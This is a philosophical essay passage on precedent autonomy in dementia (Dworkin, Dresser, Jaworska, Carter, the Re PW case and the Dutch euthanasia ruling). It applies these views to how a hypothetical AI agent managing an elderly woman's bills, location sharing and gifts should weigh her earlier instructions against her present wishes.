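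The agent shouldn't need 95% confidence to act on a prediction that Ruth would have wanted it to stop, because acting on that prediction reduces the agent's power. It can tell Maureen and hold the next savings transfer with less confidence than that, though it should keep paying the rent in the meantime.

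## When earlier instructions and present wishes conflict

Sometimes Ruth will tell the people deciding for her what she wants, and it will be the opposite of what she wrote earlier. Suppose that at 76 she let her agent share her location with Daniel, and at 82, with moderate dementia, she tells it to stop following her. If she still has capacity for that decision, her present answer settles it. Otherwise, somebody has to choose between her earlier instruction and her present wish.

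Philosophers use the term precedent autonomy for the idea that a person's right to run her own life includes deciding, while she has capacity, what should happen after she loses it. Most of the debate is about life-saving treatment, where the stakes are far higher than in most of an AI agent's tasks.

### Margo, and Dworkin's case for the earlier self

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. According to Carter's *Advance Directives* (2022), she painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and did not seem to remember people's names. Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had once signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. If she now needs such treatment, should her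 doctors let her die?

Dworkin thought they should, and gave two arguments. The first is that we respect autonomy to protect people's ability to live by their own sense of what matters, not because they usually know what is good for them. He points out that many smokers don't act in their own interests, and we let them smoke anyway. Margo has lost that ability, so on this view her doctors should follow the last decision she made while she still had it.

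The second argument is about what is good for her. Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal, from critical interests, which are interests in having the things we value come about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, a sailor's wish to preserve his wooden boat is a critical interest, and someone can still satisfy it for his sake after he dies. The argument needs three claims:

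- Critical interests take priority when they conflict with experiential ones.
- They can survive a person's ability to think about them.
- Someone with dementia as advanced as Margo's cannot form new ones.

If all three are true, treating Margo gives her more pleasant days but damages something that matters more for her life as a whole. Critics have disputed each claim.

The argument also applies later in dementia than a company might assume. Dworkin accepts that people can lose the capacity for complicated decisions while still making simple ones well. In his view, their old instructions take priority only once they have lost the general ability to act from a sense of who they are. Ruth can't judge a savings transfer, but she chooses her own coat and knows whom she trusts, so even Dworkin would not let her agent ignore her present wishes as soon as a doctor's letter arrives.

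### Dresser's case for the present patient

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replies that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future. It may be sad that Margo ended up with the life she had hoped to avoid, but letting her die would not change that. Her doctors should do what is best for the woman in front of them, who enjoys her painting.

Dresser also doubts that critical interests are as important as Dworkin claims. Many people live day to day and have no overall plan for dementia to spoil. When Margo signed the directive, she couldn't know how dementia would feel to her or what treatments doctors could offer by then.

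Dresser's view doesn't easily account for interests like the sailor's, since most people think it makes sense to keep a promise to someone who has died. Another objection is that if only present interests counted, then once a Jehovah's Witness passed out, his doctors could give him the blood transfusion he had refused. But an unconscious man has no present wish that conflicts with his refusal, so Dresser could consistently respect it and still treat Margo.

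### Jaworska's case for present values

Agnieszka Jaworska challenges the claim that people like Margo can't form new critical interests. Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines two abilities, holding values and acting on them. Dementia often damages the ability to act on values long before the ability to hold them. A woman may still care about her family or about helping others, but be too confused to work out how to act on those values.

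Jaworska distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it. People think they are right to value what they value, their self-respect depends on it, and it matters to them apart from any pleasure it brings. Ruth's wish for a biscuit is a desire, but if she insists on paying her own way and would be ashamed to owe anyone money, she is expressing a value, even if she can no longer read a bill. On Jaworska's view, Ruth still has autonomy to respect, and the people around her should help her act on her values. An AI agent could be good at this, since it can handle the payment for her.

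Dworkin could reply that these apparent values aren't really hers because dementia has produced them, much as a drug might. That is hard to believe of a value she has held all her life, but more plausible if she suddenly becomes hostile to everyone she loved. Jaworska's argument also stops applying once a person no longer values anything, and it is hard to tell when that happens. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin would require less than Jaworska does. She would protect people's ability to control their own experience for as long as they can make choices at all, which would give even Ruth's wish for a biscuit some authority.

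### Whether she is still the same person

Another objection to Margo's directive is that a different person wrote it. On one influential theory, someone remains the same person over time because memories and other psychological links connect their earlier and later selves. Severe dementia breaks most of those links. If it breaks enough of them, the woman who signed the directive no longer exists, and she had no right to decide whether someone else should live.

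This conclusion would have strange effects outside medicine. Ruth's lease, savings and power of attorney would all belong to a woman who no longer existed, and Daniel could claim his inheritance while his mother was still alive. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, avoid this by treating identity as biological. Someone with severe dementia may no longer be the same person in the psychological sense, or a person at all, but she is still the same human being, and she wrote the directive because she was worried about that human being's future.

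Some philosophers defend directives even if dementia produces someone new. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock suggest that if the successor is no longer a person, the earlier self has something like a property right over the successor, similar to the right to decide what happens to one's corpse. Persad (2019) also appeals to rights over one's body after death in *Advance directives, personal identity, and the body*. The comparison is uncomfortable because a corpse can't be frightened or enjoy music. It also gives an AI agent little guidance, since a right over Ruth's body would not settle whether the agent should share her location.

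Jeff McMahan accepts that the same individual survives but thinks weaker psychological links give the earlier and later selves less reason to care about each other's interests. He would still usually favour the earlier self, whose interests belong to the longer and fuller part of the life. Jaworska replies in her encyclopedia entry that this depends on what each self stands to lose. If Margo's earlier preference for dying was only mild, her present interest in staying alive should take priority. Weighing what each self stands to lose is much more useful for Ruth than a theory of identity, because most of the settings she chose at 74 expressed mild preferences.

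### Changed preferences and authentic ones

Walsh argues in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* that dementia transforms a person's thinking in a way that makes her new preferences legitimate. The idea comes from the philosopher Laurie Ann Paul, who uses becoming a parent as an example. People can't fully know beforehand what parenthood will be like, and it changes the standards by which they judge it. If dementia is similar, we should have less confidence in instructions written before it.

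Wijsbek and Nys make three replies. First, people can learn a good deal about dementia by watching relatives who have it, and many of those relatives are not happy. Second, some people object to the decline itself, however pleasant it might feel. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh, for example, expects that being happy watching the Teletubbies would be the worst part. Third, someone with severe dementia has lost sight of her old values, unlike a religious convert, who has reconsidered and rejected them.

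These replies have some force for a directive about dying but less for one about software. Ruth may have watched her mother live with dementia, but at 74 she had never met anyone who had developed dementia after living with an AI agent for eight years. Few people would feel that their whole life had lost its meaning because they later came to dislike an AI agent in their home.

Carter tries to replace the contest between autonomy and well-being with a single question about which preferences are authentic. Dworkin seems to count a preference as authentic only if it fits a coherent life story. Carter objects that people change too much for that, and recalls being certain at 18 that life would be incomplete without a chance at a career in music. Adapting work by John Christman, Carter treats a preference as authentic if the person would not feel deeply alienated from it on reflection. Margo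 can't reflect in this way, so someone else has to imagine what she would think if she were as she is now but able to reflect. Her contentment is steady and nothing suggests she would reject it, so on Carter's account her doctors should treat her.

A wish expressed in a passing state does not count as a settled preference. A drinker who gives his partner the key to the wine cooler and asks her not to return it will probably reject his craving once it has passed. Likewise, a Jehovah's Witness who begs once for a blood transfusion while delirious will probably reject that request after the delirium ends. Ruth's message from the hospital ward calling Daniel a thief probably also reflects a passing state, though a suspicion she repeated for months after recovering would not.

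Carter would still follow many directives. If Margo had refused resuscitation because it might break her ribs and would probably fail, her doctors should assume that she still dislikes pain. They should set the refusal aside only if its sole purpose was to avoid living with dementia. Doctors can make this distinction only if people write down their reasons. Ruth's directive would be much more useful if it explained that she ruled out gifts because a man on the telephone had once talked her into giving him £600.

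The weak point in Carter's argument is the imagined reflection. A Margo who could suddenly think clearly about her whole life might be horrified by it. Carter excludes this possibility because the real Margo shows no such concern and will never regain that ability. But this comes close to assuming that her present wishes should take priority. Carter also accepts that different people reflecting on her behalf could reach different conclusions.

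### What English law does with later behaviour

In England and Wales, an advance refusal of treatment is invalid if the person has acted in a way clearly inconsistent with it. Section 25(2)(c) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* leaves open whether this includes conduct after the person loses capacity. In *Advance Decisions*, Ruck Keene (2026) sets out the narrow reading, which counts only earlier conduct. This reading would give doctors a clear rule, but it could force them to withhold treatment from a patient who was begging for it.

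In *Re PW* (2021), Poole, a judge of the Court of Protection, rejected the narrow reading. Mrs W, an 80-year-old Jehovah's Witness with Alzheimer's disease, had a bleeding stomach tumour. In 2001 she had signed a document refusing blood "under any and all circumstances". Twenty years later a geriatrician asked whether she would accept a transfusion to save her life, and she agreed, provided the blood was "clean". Half an hour later she refused, and answered "In that case, I'll die" when the doctor told her that she would die without it.

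The geriatrician first thought Mrs W had capacity to refuse, then changed his mind. He came to think that her refusal was a recited formula and that her earlier agreement had shown some actual thought. After an overnight telephone hearing, Poole found that she lacked capacity, that her advance decision was no longer valid and that a transfusion was in her best interests.

The result is troubling if we look only at what she told her doctors, because she had also refused blood when speaking to two others. The judge had also heard that she had recently insisted that a mistaken "do not resuscitate" notice be removed, and that she had never told her children about the 2001 document. But wanting resuscitation is compatible with refusing blood. In an earlier case, *Re QQ*, another judge had suggested that fleeting statements in favour of treatment would not cancel a valid refusal. Under these cases,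 someone without capacity can undo her earlier refusal, but it is unclear how consistent she has to be.

A person can't get round section 25(2)(c) by adding a clause telling others to ignore her later behaviour. Ruck Keene explains that such a clause is not binding, although the rest of the document can survive. These rules cover only medical treatment, but if a confused patient's behaviour can invalidate a signed and witnessed refusal of blood, it would be odd for a setting in an app to be harder to override. The clause in Ruth's directive that keeps the rent and the tablets going for 14 days despite her objections is easier to defend, because it delays acting on her objection while Maureen talks to her and doesn't order anyone to ignore it.

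### A Dutch case in which the document prevailed

In 2016 a geriatrician in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia, whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel. Her mother had spent 12 years in an institution with dementia. After her own diagnosis in 2012, Mrs Cornel asked in writing for euthanasia if she could no longer live at home with her husband. When she updated the request in 2015, she asked for euthanasia "when I deem the time is right".

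Mrs Cornel entered a nursing home the next year. There she wandered the corridors at night looking for her husband, cried a great deal and told staff about 20 times a day that she wanted to die. Yet when the geriatrician asked three times whether to help her die, she never said yes, and once answered that this would be going too far. The geriatrician consulted two independent doctors, the staff and the family, who all agreed that Mrs Cornel's suffering was unbearable. On the day of the euthanasia, the geriatrician put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her. Mrs Cornel half rose during the final injection, and her son-in-law laid her back down. The geriatrician thought the movement was a reflex.

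Prosecutors charged the geriatrician, but a district court acquitted her, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in April 2020. The court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* explains that a doctor may act on an earlier written request from a patient with advanced dementia if all the other legal conditions are met, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. In a second judgment, the court also cancelled a written reprimand against her. According to DutchNews.nl (2020), the committees that review euthanasia cases then told doctors that they had room to interpret such requests.

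This ruling supports precedent autonomy less than it might seem to. The court permitted doctors to follow a written request but did not require it, and a patient as contented as Margo would not have met the condition on suffering. Wijsbek and Nys point out that Mrs Cornel's directive and her present well-being supported the same decision. *Dutch court approves euthanasia for people with dementia* (2020), by Alliance VITA, a French group that campaigns against euthanasia, quotes a passage from the ruling that allows doctors to infer from a patient's words or conduct that her condition isn't the one she described.

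Even people who accept the outcome may dislike the hidden sedative. Wijsbek and Nys defend the geriatrician but sympathise with those who find it wrong to kill a conscious person who doesn't know what is happening. An AI agent can act secretly far more easily than a doctor, because users don't see most of its work.

### Three conflicts with Ruth's agent

At 76, Ruth agreed to share her location so that Daniel could find her if she got lost. At 82, she tells the agent to stop following her and leaves her phone at home. Dworkin's argument gives Daniel little support, because location sharing was probably a convenience to Ruth rather than something she valued for its own sake. She may even have accepted it so she could keep walking alone. Dresser would weigh her present annoyance against the danger of getting lost. Jaworska would ask whether Ruth is defending something she values, and her remark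 "I've always gone where I like" suggests that she is. Carter would ask whether she objects every week or did so once on a bad day.

Suppose she goes out 300 times a year and gets lost on three of those trips. Constant sharing then shows Daniel 297 ordinary walks to help with three emergencies. The agent could stop constant sharing and offer to send her location only if she isn't home after two hours. If she refuses that too and keeps getting lost, Daniel and Maureen may need to arrange company for her walks, which protects her better than a phone she leaves behind.

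The agent could also play her a recording in which she explained, at 76, why she wanted Daniel to know where she was. Vulliermet and Kenis (2024) discuss a disturbing version of this from the film *Still Alice*. A professor with early Alzheimer's records a video telling her future self to take a lethal dose of sleeping pills, and later finds it without remembering what it means. Ruth's message would be far more benign, but she might obey it because she sees herself speaking, without weighing the reasons. The agent could reasonably play it once as a reminder, but it shouldn't keep playing it until she gives in.

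**Ruth ruled out gifts but now wants to give £5,000 to her cleaner, who has been kind to her.** Dworkin would probably uphold the ban if it protected something important to Ruth, such as being able to afford care at home. Dresser would compare the pleasure of giving with Ruth's need for the money. For Jaworska, Ruth's gratitude may be a real value that deserves a response, even though she can't judge how giving away £5,000 would affect her future. On Carter's view, Ruth's fondness for the cleaner could be settled even if the amount is not, and her reason for the ban still applies if she feared being cheated.

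The agent should not send the £5,000. But Ruth may well have the capacity to decide on a £20 box of chocolates, and her directive covers only decisions she can't make. The agent should help her choose a box so she can thank the cleaner. If the cleaner keeps asking for the £5,000, Maureen will want to know.

**Ruth chose the agent and is now frightened by its voice.** She hears it from the kitchen and thinks there is a man in the flat. None of the theories gives her a good reason to put up with this. She chose the agent to pay bills and order tablets, which it can do silently. It should turn the voice off, tell Maureen, and send its messages on paper or through someone Ruth knows.

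The decision is harder if she fears the agent itself and tells Maureen to get rid of it. Keeping it running in secret would calm her, but it would repeat the deception in the Dutch case on a much smaller scale. Daniel could move the rent to a standing order under his power of attorney, and her pharmacy could deliver the tablets. Little would then justify keeping something she fears. Dworkin might hesitate if she had chosen the agent because she valued her independence from her son, but she now depends on other people to calm her after it speaks.

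### Whether "stop" should count for more than "do it"

In two of these conflicts, Ruth's present refusal prevails over her earlier agreement, but her request for a large gift fails. Similarly, in medicine, advance refusals of treatment can bind doctors but advance requests can't. Wijsbek and Nys argue that doctors always violate a patient's autonomy when they treat her against her will, but not when they decline to end her life at her request, because no doctor has a duty to kill.

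That argument is about what one person can require of another, so it doesn't show that a confused "no" should always take priority over a confused "yes". The difference might just be that refusals tend to be safer and easier to reverse. Comparing small and large examples of both refusals and agreements helps separate these explanations.

| Ruth's present wish | Her earlier instruction | Harm if following the present wish is a mistake | Can someone undo it? | What the agent should do |
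|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop talking to me | Use the voice | Small | Yes, at once | Stop |
| Stop ordering my heart tablets | Keep ordering them | Large | Not if she becomes seriously ill | Keep ordering while Maureen talks to her |
| Buy me a cake | Buy no sweets | Small | Mostly | Buy it |
| Give away £5,000 | Make no gifts | Large | Rarely | Don't send it |

One of Ruth's two refusals and one of her two requests succeed, and the others fail. So the size of the harm and the chance of undoing it explain these four answers better than whether Ruth is asking the agent to stop or to act. This fits Jaworska's suggestion that substantial interests should outweigh minor ones, whichever self they belong to.

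Overriding a present refusal differs from overriding a present request even when the harm is about equal. Suppose Ruth once arranged a weekly cleaner for £40 and now wants to cancel, or once ruled out a cleaner and now wants one. A wasted £40 and an untidy week do roughly equal harm, and she could change either decision the following week. But if the agent ignores her refusal, someone she has told to stay away walks into her bedroom, whereas if it ignores her request, she only goes without a cleaner. One could count the intrusion as a further harm, which would explain the difference, but a company that considered only money and health would miss it.

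This extra weight applies to refusals of things that happen to Ruth's body, home or attention, and much less to refusals of a payment she never notices. The wording can also mislead, because almost any request can be phrased as a refusal. If Ruth says "stop keeping my money from the cleaner", she is still asking for a £5,000 gift.

Harm and reversibility don't explain why the gift needs valid consent either. Suppose Ruth had £2 million, so that losing £5,000 would make no difference to her. The agent still couldn't send the money on her word alone, because giving away her property requires her authority, and she can no longer grant that for a decision of that size. The agent usually needs no such authority to stop doing something. Ruth allowed it to share her location but didn't oblige it to, so it can stop without breaking any instruction.

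The rent and the tablets are different because she did instruct the agent to continue, and stopping could do her serious harm. If she still objects when the 14 days in her directive run out, someone with authority over her money or health has to decide.
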